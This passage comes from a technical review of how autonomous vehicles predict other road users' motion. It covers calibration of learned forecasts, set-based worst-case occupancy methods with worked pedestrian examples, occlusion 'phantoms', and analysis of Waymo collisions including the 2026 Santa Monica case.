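Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the pedestrian's actual position. They argue that a network can improve its score most easily by moving the centre of the forecast closer to the truth, without learning a realistic spread. Overfitting may also contribute. They report that the ETH recordings were too few for the models to learn well, and a model that has almost memorised its training tracks makes only small errors on them.

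The version of Social-LSTM in the last row was underconfident. Its designers trained it with an extra penalty whenever the pedestrian was far from the centre of the predicted ellipse, relative to the ellipse's size. Larger ellipses reduced this penalty, and the model's 39% region contained 74% of outcomes. Whether a predictor is over- or underconfident therefore depends partly on how its designers trained it.

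Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues proposed an objective that directly compares the spread of a model's errors with the spread a Gaussian should have. Using this objective with the DSTIGCN model cut the average gap between stated and actual coverage over 100 confidence levels from 0.109 to 0.056.

When DSTIGCN was trained on three locations and tested on the fourth, the original model's average gap rose from 0.109 to 0.196, and the gap of the version with the new objective rose from 0.056 to 0.152. The new objective therefore reduced the gap almost as much at unseen locations as at familiar ones, but the remaining gap at unseen locations was still larger than the original model's gap at familiar ones.

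At ETH, the original model's forecasts became more accurate, with displacement error falling from 1.14 m to 0.93 m, probably because the other three locations supplied more training data. But its calibration became worse, with the calibration gap growing from 0.157 to 0.274. An operator that checked only accuracy in a new city could miss this kind of decline in calibration.

The published gaps for unseen locations are absolute values, so they don't show whether the regions became too small or too large. They are good evidence that calibration gets worse in unfamiliar places, but not that predictors become more overconfident there.

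Better calibration usually reduced collisions. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues put a small simulated robot into the recorded crowds and had it plan with each predictor. The new objective lowered the collision rate in 10 of 16 combinations of model and location and raised it in five.

### Coverage with imperfect tracks

The pedestrian models above received clean tracks, which a vehicle never has. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) tested three predictors on the output of a real tracking program, which included jitter and mix-ups between people who were close together. The footage came from fixed surveillance cameras, so the errors will differ from those of a moving vehicle with lidar.

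Predictors trained on clean tracks had poor coverage. On footage of a street in Oxford, the regions meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained 26%, 75% and 83%, depending on the model. On a second dataset, VIRAT, they contained 38%, 72% and 76%.

Smoothing the tracks did not solve this. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a steady path from noisy measurements, reduced the average displacement error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in four of them the 95% regions then contained fewer of the actual outcomes. In those four, smoothing shrank the regions by more than the improvement in accuracy justified.

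Da Silva Martins and colleagues had more success when they trained the predictors on tracks with realistic errors and gave them a measure of how reliable each position was. On the Oxford footage, coverage of the 95% regions rose to 86%, 95% and 98%. The average region grew from 0.8 to 8 m² for the model that had started at 26% coverage, but shrank from 10.8 to 8.8 m² for the one that had started at 83%, because that model now placed its regions better.

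The experiment doesn't include the same models' coverage on clean tracks, so it is unclear how much of the original shortfall came from tracking errors. The large improvement after retraining suggests that these errors caused much of it. Calibration on clean benchmark data is therefore a poor guide to calibration on a vehicle.

### New places and more dangerous scenes

Wang and colleagues write that most prediction methods become much less accurate on data they weren't built for. In recent tests, the loss of accuracy varied widely between models.

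Xu and colleagues tested models trained on Argoverse 2 on Argoverse 1, without further training. The closest forecast from one model, DeMo, had a final error of 2.03 m after three seconds, compared with 0.90 m when DeMo was trained on Argoverse 1. Its miss rate was 25% instead of 7%. MoCAR's accuracy fell much less, with an error of 1.24 m instead of 0.91 m and a miss rate of 11% instead of 8%.

Part of this loss comes from poorer input data, not just unfamiliar traffic. Argoverse 1 provides only two seconds of history and gives positions without speeds or headings, which Xu and colleagues had to estimate. After ten further passes through a small amount of Argoverse 1 training data, MoCAR recovered most of the lost accuracy, and its error fell to 0.92 m.

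Prediction errors can differ as much between manoeuvres as between datasets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) applies a simple forecast of constant speed and heading to nearly 50,000 tracks from nuScenes, another driving dataset. 90% of errors were below 20.2 m during straight driving and below 29.7 m during turns. A learned predictor would do much better on both, but the comparison shows that a margin based on straight driving can be much too small for a turn.

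The SafeShift benchmark of 2024 tests how predictors perform in dangerous scenes by training them on ordinary scenes and keeping risky ones for the test. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) adapted this idea to about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They scored each scene by how much the ego vehicle had to take other road users into account, and kept the top 15% for testing.

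Four learned models then had final errors 8% to 21% larger than on familiar scenes. With a random split, the difference was below 2%. Navarro and colleagues also measured a "collision rate", which is how often a predicted path came within 0.25 m of another road user's actual path. It rose by between 21% and 45%. For MTR, the largest of the four models, it rose from 5.5% to 7.0%.

The measure counts forecasts that would have run into another road user, not actual collisions, of which there were none in this test. Such a forecast usually means that the model failed to predict that one road user would make way for another. Some of the increase comes from the choice of scenes, because paths cross more often in the held-back group. A simple model that used neither the map nor the other road users had an increase of 8%. The learned models' larger increases suggest that they also became worse at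 predicting how road users interact.

The probabilities behind these forecasts were not very informative. Navarro and colleagues report both the plain final error and Brier-minFDE, which adds a penalty for giving the closest path a low probability. For AutoBot, the smallest of the four learned models, this penalty is 0.69 in every test. A model that gives each of its six paths a probability of one sixth would have the same penalty, since (1 − 1/6)² ≈ 0.69, so AutoBot's probabilities apparently gave no information about which path was more likely. Wayformer, which had the smallest displacement errors, had a penalty of 0.48 on familiar scenes and 0.49 on the more dangerous ones. This corresponds to a probability of roughly 30% for the closest path in both groups.

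Predictions also got worse on unfamiliar road layouts. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2022), Bahari and colleagues altered the roads in recorded scenes, for example by adding bends. For more than 60% of scenes, they found an alteration that made predictors predict paths that left the road. Navarro and colleagues tested predictors on real layouts that differed from those used in training. Errors in the predicted final position rose by about 8% for MTR and Wayformer, 17% for SceneTransformer and 37% for AutoBot.

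The two results can't be compared directly, though the newer one looks milder, because Bahari and colleagues searched for layouts that would make the models fail. The layouts that Navarro and colleagues held back from training were simpler than the ones in the training data, and most were long, straight roads with few crossings. Models trained on complicated junctions still misjudged how far vehicles would travel along these roads, so a predictor can do badly on a road that is easy for a human driver if it differs from the roads in the training data.

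None of these tests measured calibration directly. They show that forecasts become less accurate under such changes, but a predictor could remain well calibrated by widening its regions by the right amount. The pedestrian results from unseen locations suggest that predictors often don't do this.

### Forecasts that follow the map

Xu and colleagues manually examined cases in which MoCAR's forecasts were far off. In the examples they show, the forecast was a reasonable continuation along the lanes, but the road user did something less common or chose a direction late. Sometimes the path the road user took was hardly evident from the map. They don't report how many of the large errors were of this kind.

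The training data make this error likely. Xu and colleagues divided the Argoverse 2 validation tracks into about 682,000 1.5-second pieces. Road users were stationary in 58% of them and moved almost straight in another 35%. They turned by 45 degrees or more in only 860 pieces, about one in 800. A model trained on such data can reduce its average error more by refining its forecasts of ordinary driving than by learning rare manoeuvres.

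Road users usually follow the mapped lanes, which is why designers give prediction models the map. When a road user does something else, the error becomes dangerous if the model gave the lane-following path nearly all the probability. Several forecasts before the Tempe crash did this, as did the forecast in Cruise's left-turn crash.

Rare prediction errors are hard to find in average scores. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 turns back halfway across a road and the model never predicts it. If each case adds 5 m of error, the average displacement error rises by only 5 mm. Rare errors can also have little effect on measures of calibration. A model that gives turning back a probability of zero, when the right figure is 0.1%, is off by only 0.1 percentage points, but its planner will never prepare for it.

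### Disengagements in California

Reports of *disengagements* give partial information about operators' own software. A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, either because the system detects a fault or because the test driver takes over. California has required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report their disengagements each year, with a cause for each.

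Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015, before its self-driving project became Waymo. It attributed eight of the 341 disengagements it listed (2.3%) to incorrect prediction of other road users' behaviour and 119 to perception problems.

The 2.3% figure depends heavily on how Google sorted the cases. Google attributed another 23 disengagements to reckless road users and 55 to unwanted manoeuvres by its own vehicle. Reckless drivers often behave in ways the software did not expect, and a wrong prediction can easily cause an unwanted manoeuvre. If all of those cases involved prediction errors, the share would be 86 out of 341, or 25%. The report does not give enough detail to narrow the range between 2.3% and 25%.

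Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Each has described causes in its own words, so one may attribute an event to prediction that another would attribute to planning. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will report more disengagements than one that lets the software try to recover. A fleet that drives mostly on highways also encounters fewer pedestrians than one that drives mostly in cities. Comparisons between years have the same problems whenever a company changes its categories, instructions or test area.

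A figure from 2015 is also weak evidence about current software. Newer reports cover test driving, so they leave out the growing number of driverless commercial robotaxi trips.

Even a complete and consistent set of disengagement reports would not be enough to determine whether a predictor is calibrated. A driver may take over because the planner responded badly to a correct forecast. Most wrong forecasts never lead to a disengagement, because the road user was too far away for the error to matter or the next forecast corrected it. And if a pedestrian steps out after the predictor put the chance at 5%, the predictor may still be perfectly calibrated, since one in 20 such pedestrians should step out. Checking this would also require data on the pedestrians who were given a 5% chance and did not step out, which disengagement reports leave out.

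## Computing everywhere another road user could be

A planner that relies on forecasts is unprepared when a road user does something the predictor gave little or no probability. *Set-based prediction* computes all the ground a road user could occupy, given limits on their speed and acceleration, and the planner keeps the ego vehicle off that ground. The method uses no probabilities, so it can't be overconfident in the way the pedestrian models above were. Its safety depends on whether the road user stays within the limits.

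### From possible states to occupied ground

The calculation starts with a set of possible current states, because sensors measure position, speed and heading with some error. If a pedestrian's measured speed is 1.4 m/s and the error is at most 0.2 m/s, the set includes every speed from 1.2 to 1.6 m/s.

The program then works out where each of those states could lead. The *reachable set* at time t is

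R(t) = all states x(t) that start in X₀ and obey the limits at every moment from 0 to t,

where X₀ is the set of possible current states. A state includes speed and direction as well as position. To get from states to ground, the program takes the positions in R(t) and adds the road user's body around each one. This gives the *worst-case occupancy*, which is the worst case only within the stated limits.

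Exact reachable sets are often impossible or slow to compute, so programs use a larger, simpler shape that is certain to contain the exact set. This is an *over-approximation*, written O(t) ⊇ occ(R(t)), where occ stands for the ground occupied. The guarantee still holds because a path that avoids the larger shape also avoids the exact set. The excess only reduces the road space the vehicle can use. If the shape left out even a small part of the exact set, a road user who obeyed every limit could be in that part. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which describes a planner for streets with blocked views, explicitly states that its safety argument requires reachable sets that are exact or too large.

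Programs can also combine several rough shapes. If one calculation proves that a cyclist must be inside shape A and another that they must be inside shape B, the cyclist must be where the two overlap. The overlap is often much smaller than either shape, and it still contains every position the cyclist could reach within the limits.

The shapes have to cover whole intervals of time. A car at 13.4 m/s travels 3.35 m in a quarter of a second, so a program that checked only separate instants could miss a collision that happens between those instants.

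### A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s

*Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues, 2018) treats a pedestrian as a point that can accelerate in any direction at up to 0.6 m/s² and can't exceed 2.0 m/s, roughly the speed at which people switch from walking to running. The predicted area is the overlap between the area the pedestrian could reach under the acceleration limit and the area they could reach under the speed limit.

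Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, and we ignore measurement error and body size for now. If we apply only the acceleration limit a, the pedestrian's possible positions after time t fill a circle of radius ½at², centred on where the pedestrian would be at constant velocity. If a is 0.6 m/s², then after 2 s the centre is 2.8 m ahead and the radius is 1.2 m, so the circle runs from 1.6 m to 4.0 m ahead.

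The speed limit cuts off the front of this circle. A pedestrian who accelerates as hard as the model allows covers 1.7 m in the first second, reaches 2.0 m/s, and can cover at most another 2.0 m in the next second. The front edge is therefore 3.7 m ahead, the rear edge stays at 1.6 m, and the region extends 1.2 m to either side.

Koschi and colleagues assume a body radius of 0.35 m for the pedestrian, which extends the region to between 1.25 and 4.05 m ahead. Measurement error extends it further, to between about 0.6 and 4.4 m with the smallest errors they assumed for pedestrians recorded from a moving vehicle (0.19 m in position and 0.21 m/s in speed).

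These limits leave out some ordinary behaviour. A pedestrian slowing at 0.6 m/s² needs 2.3 s to stop from walking pace, but people can stop within a step. Someone who slows evenly to a stop over half a second travels only 0.35 m, well short of the rear edge at 1.6 m. If an ego vehicle planned to pass close behind that pedestrian, they would still be in its way, much as Zoox's robotaxi steered towards space that the other car never left. The limits also exclude anyone who breaks into a run.

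Larger limits would include both. Stopping within half a second takes 2.8 m/s², so suppose the limits are 3 m/s² and 5 m/s, a moderate running speed. The table shows how far ahead of the pedestrian the edges of the region are, again ignoring body size and measurement error. Negative distances are behind the pedestrian.

| Time ahead | Rear and front edge, limits 0.6 m/s² and 2.0 m/s | Rear and front edge, limits 3 m/s² and 5 m/s |
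|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.1 m to 1.7 m | −0.1 m to 2.9 m |
| 2 s | 1.6 m to 3.7 m | −3.2 m to 7.8 m |
| 3 s | 1.5 m to 5.7 m | −9.3 m to 12.8 m |

After 2 s, the area is about 4 m² with the smaller limits and 102 m² with the larger ones, 25 times as large. The radius of the acceleration circle grows with the square of time, so its area grows with the fourth power of time until the speed limit takes effect.

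The last rear edge is also an over-approximation. A pedestrian who turned round and ran back as hard as the larger limits allow would be 8.2 m behind the starting point after 3 s, because they would reach their maximum speed of 5 m/s before then. The overlap of the two simple shapes extends to 9.3 m, so the ego vehicle has to avoid an extra 1.1 m that the pedestrian can't reach.

For traffic, the sideways reach matters most. Suppose the pedestrian is walking along the pavement, 1 m from the kerb. With the smaller limits, their region extends 0.55 m into the road after 2 s, body included, and a 2 m wide vehicle still fits in the rest of a 3.5 m lane. With the larger limits, the region extends more than 5 m into the road, covering the whole lane. A vehicle whose planner used the larger limits without further assumptions could hardly drive past anyone on a pavement.

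### Cutting the region down with maps and traffic rules

These methods usually also assume that road users stay where the map and the traffic rules allow them to be. Koschi and colleagues keep only the part of the pedestrian's region that lies on pavements or on crossings where the pedestrian has priority. They exclude the rest of the road unless the pedestrian has started to break the rule or can no longer avoid breaking it.

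Motor vehicles and bicycles need more shapes, because they have lanes to follow and can't move sideways. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, describe the version for all three kinds of road user, which extends their open-source prediction tool SPOT. Its default limits are:

| Road user | Acceleration or braking | Speed |
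|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 8.0 m/s² | 70 m/s, and 120% of the speed limit |
| Cyclist | 3.5 m/s² | 12.0 m/s |
| Pedestrian | 1.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s |

The extra shapes shrink the region that an oncoming car could reach. If the car is travelling at 13.4 m/s and only the acceleration limit applies, its centre could be anywhere in a circle of 16 m radius after 2 s, between 10.8 and 42.8 m further on. SPOT also assumes that the acceleration a car's engine can supply falls as speed rises above 7 m/s, and that the driver won't exceed the speed limit by more than 20%. On a road with a limit of 50 km/h, these assumptions bring the front edge of the region back to about 32 m. If the car may not reverse, the rear edge moves up slightly, to 11.2 m, where the car would stop under full braking.

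The circle of positions that a car could physically reach would cover both sides of the road. In his dissertation, *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (2021), Koschi points out that an autonomous vehicle could not even pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road if it had to allow for everything physically possible. SPOT therefore assumes that drivers may change to any lane that runs in their direction, but not to one that runs against it. In bends, it measures a car's progress along the shortest path through the lane, which follows the inside of every curve, so that no real driver can get further than predicted.

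SPOT also subtracts some ground, because a car can't reach the area inside its tightest turning circle and a driver may not cut in too closely in front of the ego vehicle. The program must underestimate this subtracted area rather than overestimate it, as it does elsewhere, because somebody could be anywhere it wrongly subtracts.

Removing only the forbidden ground leaves the region larger than it needs to be. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) gives the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s, 22 m before a no-passing zone. Removing the forbidden part of the opposite lane still leaves the part before the zone. But a car 1 m over the line there, and driving parallel to it, needs about 13 m to get back even if it brakes and steers at the assumed limit of 9 m/s² in each direction. If it is closer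 to the zone than that, it can't avoid breaking the rule. Kochdumper and Bak's program finds the starting states and inputs that lead to a later violation and removes those too. The resulting region is smaller and still contains every legal movement, though they demonstrated this on only one scene, one second ahead.

All these reductions narrow the guarantee to road users who stay within the motion limits and also follow the assumed rules. The same condition applies to newer systems such as *SanDRA* (2025), which uses set-based prediction to check driving decisions proposed by a large language model. Choosing those rules and deciding what to assume about road users hidden from view are separate questions.

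### When a road user breaks an assumption

People break traffic rules, so both versions of the method compare each new measurement with the assumptions and drop or loosen the ones that no longer hold. Numerical limits are simple to loosen. If a pedestrian is moving at 3 m/s, above the assumed limit, SPOT raises that person's limit to the measured speed plus a buffer.

For a pedestrian who leaves the pavement, Koschi and colleagues loosen the rules in stages:

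1. A pedestrian who has stepped off the kerb may occupy a strip of road 1 m wide.
2. If the pedestrian can't stop before entering the road, or can't stay within the strip, the region also includes the space needed to stop at 0.6 m/s². From 1.4 m/s that is 1.6 m.
3. If the pedestrian can't stop within that space either, or has gone too far into the road, the region includes a corridor 2 m wide that leads straight across.

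The program can detect some violations before they happen by looking for a future moment when no position satisfies both the pedestrian's motion limits and the rules. A person walking at 1.4 m/s towards a kerb 1 m away can't stop in time at 0.6 m/s², so the program adds part of the road to their possible positions before they leave the pavement. This doesn't work for someone who stands at the kerb and then steps out, because a stationary person can stay within both the motion limits and the rules.

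Until the program has loosened a rule, the planner may treat the road as free. Koschi and colleagues show a recorded pedestrian who has just stepped onto the road at 1.40 m/s. The predicted region covers only part of the road because the program assumes the pedestrian will stop. Half a second later, the pedestrian has taken another step and is walking at 1.58 m/s, and the region covers the full width of the road. The pedestrian stayed within the motion limits throughout, and only the assumption about stopping was wrong.

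In the earlier stopping example, a half-second delay turned a stop just short of the pedestrian into an impact at 22 mph. Koschi and colleagues simulated a pedestrian entering a crossing against a red light. The ego vehicle could have braked in time from 12.5 m/s, but from 13.8 m/s it could avoid a collision only by swerving into the next lane, which might have been occupied.

Numerical limits have the same weakness. Suppose the walking pedestrian suddenly accelerates at 3 m/s² when the program's acceleration limit is 0.6 m/s². After one second they are 2.9 m ahead of where they started, 1.2 m beyond the region's front edge. The program will have raised its limits by then, but the ego vehicle may already have committed to a gap that no longer exists.

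### Tests on recorded pedestrians

Koschi and colleagues tested the motion limits on recordings of 11 pedestrians made from a moving test vehicle. For predictions up to 2 s ahead, the predicted region always contained the person's actual position and body. They got the same result with recordings of 389 people on a street in Zurich.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. All the pedestrians in the test were walking rather than running. The test also covered only the motion limits, not the traffic rules, which are the assumptions that pedestrians most obviously break. The acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² originally came from the Zurich recordings, so it was likely to fit the people in them.

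The assumed measurement error, up to 0.96 m in position and 1.5 m/s in speed, may also have helped in the test of the 11 pedestrians. At those maximum values, the region for a pedestrian moving at 1.4 m/s would stretch from 2.7 m behind them to 7.3 m in front after 2 s, and would contain many movements that the basic limits exclude.

The calculation took 23 ms per pedestrian with the future divided into steps of 0.1 s, and 5 ms with steps of 0.5 s.

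### Test drives in and around Munich

Koschi and Althoff then tried the method in two test cars. In November 2018, a self-driving BMW 5 Series drove through a car park at 2 m/s on a fixed path that ignored pedestrians. Before each new stretch, the car checked that it could stop within 1.6 s without touching the area a nearby pedestrian could reach, assuming the pedestrian accelerated at no more than 2.0 m/s². When the check failed, the car used the braking manoeuvre it had already checked and stopped in front of the pedestrian. It drove on once the pedestrian had walked away.

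The larger test took place on public roads in March 2019. A BMW 7 Series made four drives along a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich, with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. The prediction ran live in the car and looked 3 s ahead. Over 29,818 planning steps, it produced regions for 163,715 detected road users and stationary obstacles, a total that evidently counts each one again at every step. For a 2 s horizon, computing all the regions in one step took 9.86 ms on average, on a processor slowed to 1.2 GHz to save energy. A typical step was therefore fast enough for a planner that updates several times a second.

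The planner did not run live, because the authorities had not approved it. Koschi and Althoff computed paths from the recordings afterwards. They report that the planner failed to find a safe path in only a few situations, but they don't give a number. In the example they show, the map lacked the right-of-way rule for an oncoming car, so the region predicted for that car extended across the ego vehicle's lane. This is good evidence that worst-case regions with these limits usually leave room to drive. But the ego vehicle never drove the planned paths, so the test couldn't show whether they would have been smooth or how other drivers would have reacted.

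The drives also show how often the assumptions fail. The program raised a pedestrian's assumed maximum acceleration in 6.9% of cases and their assumed maximum speed in 5.8%. Cyclists exceeded their assumed maximum acceleration in 0.6% of cases and their assumed maximum speed in 0.3%. Motor vehicles exceeded their assumed maximum acceleration in 0.03% of cases and drove faster than 120% of the speed limit in 0.2%. For 31% of cyclists, the program dropped the assumption that they stay on their mapped paths.

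According to Koschi and Althoff, most of these violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map. They consider the default limits reasonable because the raised values were only slightly higher on average, which is true for cyclists but not for pedestrians. The pedestrian acceleration limits that the program raised averaged 2.2 m/s², including a buffer of 0.5 m/s², compared with a default of 1.0 m/s². The raised speed limits averaged 3.4 m/s, compared with a default of 2.0 m/s, so some of these pedestrians were probably running.

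A violation of this kind means that the program found the limit wrong at the start of a prediction and corrected it, not that the person left the predicted region. Koschi and Althoff don't report how often the regions contained the true path during the drives, but they cite earlier tests on recordings of 1,074 vehicles in which the regions always did.

### Faster and narrower regions

Several groups have tried to compute the regions faster or make them less wasteful, and most of their methods give up part of the guarantee. Das and Ornik (2026), in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*, observe that a planner often needs to know only how far another vehicle can move towards the ego vehicle. If the vehicle's steering and acceleration responses are uncertain, the usual method computes one region for every possible response. Das and Ornik choose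 the response that carries the vehicle furthest in that direction and compute only that region. This took 0.15 s instead of 0.46 s for a simulated model-sized vehicle.

The smaller region fell short of the full one by up to 4.8% in the reported directions, or about 9 cm in the worst direction. Part of that gap may exist because the full region is larger than necessary. But a region computed from one possible response can't over-approximate all of them, so a planner would need an extra margin to keep a strict guarantee.

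Another approach bases the limits on a road user's recent motion. *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (Carrizosa-Rendon, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) estimates a car's acceleration and turning from its last five positions, covering one second. It allows a small margin around those values and computes where the car could go if it continued in that range. In a 30-second simulation of one car, the regions looked much smaller than those computed from fixed limits covering all its manoeuvres.

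The predicted regions contained the car's true position in 89% of 1,500 checks. Coverage was 100% for the first 0.4 s and fell to 77% at 2 s. The misses came mainly when the car began or ended a turn, because the limits still reflected the previous manoeuvre. Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues don't consider this critical, since the program corrects its regions at the next update. But an autonomous vehicle travelling at 30 mph needs 2.4 s to stop, so its planner has to rely on the later regions, which missed the car most often.

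Related work on pedestrians sorts recorded tracks by type of behaviour and uses tracks of the same type to compute the region a pedestrian could reach. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) introduced the idea, and *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Using Transformer-based Behavior Clustering and Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses a neural network to sort the tracks. For a person crossing illegally, the network's grouping gave a tighter region than grouping by hand. The safety of these regions depends on correct sorting, because the region for a pedestrian wrongly grouped with people who don't cross leaves out the road.

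### Learned occupancy sets

A neural network can also learn the region directly, without stated limits on speed or acceleration. Its training rewards regions that contain the road user's actual future position and penalises large ones.

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to draw an ellipse around another model's forecast for each future moment. Designers can choose how strongly to penalise area and misses, and the results show how much space extra coverage costs:

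| Training setting | Coverage after 1 s and 4 s | Average area after 1 s and 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9% and 81.1% | 2.5 and 13.4 m² |
| One tenth of the area penalty | 99.4% and 91.6% | 7.3 and 37.0 m² |
| The same, with a steeper penalty for misses | 99.8% and 96.2% | 16.7 and 96.5 m² |

Raising coverage at 4 s from 81% to 96% required seven times the area. Nearly 4% of road users still ended up outside, and coverage only measures whether a road user's centre is inside. In 150 simulated driving scenes, adding the ellipses to a planner that had used only the forecast paths cut collisions from 15 scenes (10.0%) to eight (5.3%), and the vehicle drove slightly faster on average.

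An ellipse wastes space when a driver may either turn or go straight, because it has to include the ground between the two paths. In *FloCOS*, Dong, Zhan and colleagues (2026) use up to eight polygons for each vehicle, which can lie apart. They tested their network on one vehicle in each of 1,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and counted the vehicle as covered only if its whole body stayed inside the region at every step for 2 s. They then inserted a simulated ego vehicle into the recorded traffic and counted how often it got through without colliding, leaving the road or failing to find a path.

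| Method | Coverage over 2 s | Area, as a multiple of the vehicle's own | Scenes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned polygons | 99.3% | 3.1 | 85.6% |
| Learned ellipses | 98.8% | 4.0 | 59.1% |
| Regions derived from a predictor's probabilities | 69.7% | 2.2 | 85.2% |
| Rule-based worst-case regions | 83.3% | 8.6 | 3.1% |

The completion rate doesn't measure safety. The regions in the third row missed the other vehicle in 30% of scenes, yet the ego vehicle's completion rate was almost as high as with the learned polygons.

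The last row shows Dong and colleagues' own adaptation of Koschi and Althoff's method. As expected, its large regions left the planner little room. Its low coverage is harder to explain, because an over-approximation can miss a vehicle only if the vehicle breaks an assumption or the program starts from wrong data. Koschi and Althoff had to correct their assumptions about motor vehicles in only a few per cent of cases. Dong and colleagues don't say what caused the misses, so the low coverage may reflect their adaptation or its map data more than the original method.

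Coverage of 99.3% means seven misses in 1,000 predictions. The BMW made about 91,000 predictions for moving motor vehicles on its four drives. At that miss rate, about 640 of them would have missed, though many would concern the same vehicle at successive moments and most would be harmless. The miss rate could be higher in traffic unlike the Waymo recordings, which supplied both the training and test scenes.

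Worst-case regions can also miss, as they did when pedestrians exceeded the assumed limits. But an engineer can state in advance which behaviours those regions leave out, such as a walker stopping within one step, and can enlarge the limits to include them. For a learned region, the engineer has only a measured miss rate and has to examine the misses to find out which behaviour caused them.

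## Planning for road users who cannot be seen

Forecasts and worst-case regions both start from a road user the sensors have detected. The sensors cannot detect someone hidden behind a parked van, so a learned predictor produces no forecast for that person and a set-based program reserves no space for them. The planner then treats the road beside the van as free.

Engineers call a blocked view an *occlusion*. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* lists three collisions involving Waymo vehicles and occlusions between October 2023 and April 2024. Two happened in San Francisco, one where a city bus hid a car and another where a delivery truck hid a cyclist. The third happened in Phoenix, where an SUV in the next lane hid a car that was turning left. The injuries were minor.

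### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle without passengers hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the large Chevrolet SUV ahead. She reported minor injuries.

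Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the vehicle detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that is right, the vehicle reacted quickly, and the remaining dispute is whether 17 mph was too fast beside that queue.

A slightly lower speed would have made a large difference. When a vehicle brakes at a steady rate a over a distance d, its speed falls from v₁ to v₂ according to

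v₁² − v₂² = 2ad.

For this collision, the left side is 17² − 6² = 253. A vehicle that stops in the same distance has a final speed of zero, so its initial speed could have been √253, or about 16 mph.

This calculation ignores the delay before the brakes take effect. A slower vehicle travels less far during the delay, so including the delay raises the answer a little. With the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking from the earlier examples, the vehicle could have stopped from 16.3 mph.

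The sum also leaves out timing. The girl came from the vehicle's left, and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its path. A vehicle that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her without stopping.

According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If both drivers brake at 7 m/s², Waymo's vehicle would have to start braking about 0.3 s before the human to produce this difference, which is plausible for a computer. Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed but doesn't name it in the statement.

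The comparison puts the human "in this same situation", which presumably includes the speed of 17 mph. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, objects in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. He adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. Missy Cummings, another safety expert, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged.

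NHTSA opened an inquiry, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the vehicle had been cautious enough, given the time of day and the other children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. It later asked Waymo for video showing the software's planned paths and predicted trajectories, and asked how its vehicles recognise groups of children. The planned paths could help show whether the vehicle had allowed for anyone hidden behind the queue of vehicles.

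In March, NTSB reported in its preliminary findings that the collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. The vehicle was within the speed limit. At 15 mph, assuming the same delay and braking, it would have stopped with a little under a metre to spare. NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned NHTSA's inquiry into the collision but reported no outcome.

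### A phantom at each edge of the view

A planner can allow for hidden road users by assuming that there is one just out of sight wherever somebody could emerge. Researchers call this hypothetical road user a *phantom*. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) works out the method for hidden vehicles.

Their program first draws the area the sensors can see, which ends in each direction at the nearest obstacle or the limit of the sensors' range. It then finds every place where the border of this area crosses a mapped lane. Many of these places don't matter, for example because the lane never meets the ego vehicle's route or its traffic is driving out of view. The program discards those and puts one phantom at each of the others.

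Nobody knows what a hidden driver is doing, so each phantom has a range of possible states:

- Its position can be anywhere along the edge of the view within the lane.
- Its heading can differ from the lane's direction by up to 22.5 degrees.
- Its speed can be anything from zero to 110% of the speed limit.

From these states the program computes a worst-case occupancy as it would for a visible vehicle, assuming acceleration and braking of up to 10 m/s². On a road with a limit of 11 m/s, the phantom's front could be 24 m past the edge of the view after 2 s, while a phantom that started at rest might not have moved. The ego vehicle then can't use any of the road between those two positions. One phantom per edge is enough, because a vehicle hidden further back can't overtake one that starts at the edge at the highest assumed speed.

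The planner limits the ego vehicle's speed using the same kind of braking check as in the BMW's car-park test, repeated every 0.1 s with the phantoms' regions included. If the check fails, the planner tries a lower acceleration before it resorts to the last braking manoeuvre that passed. As the vehicle nears a corner, it sees further along the crossing road, so the phantom moves back with the edge of the view and eventually the vehicle can go.

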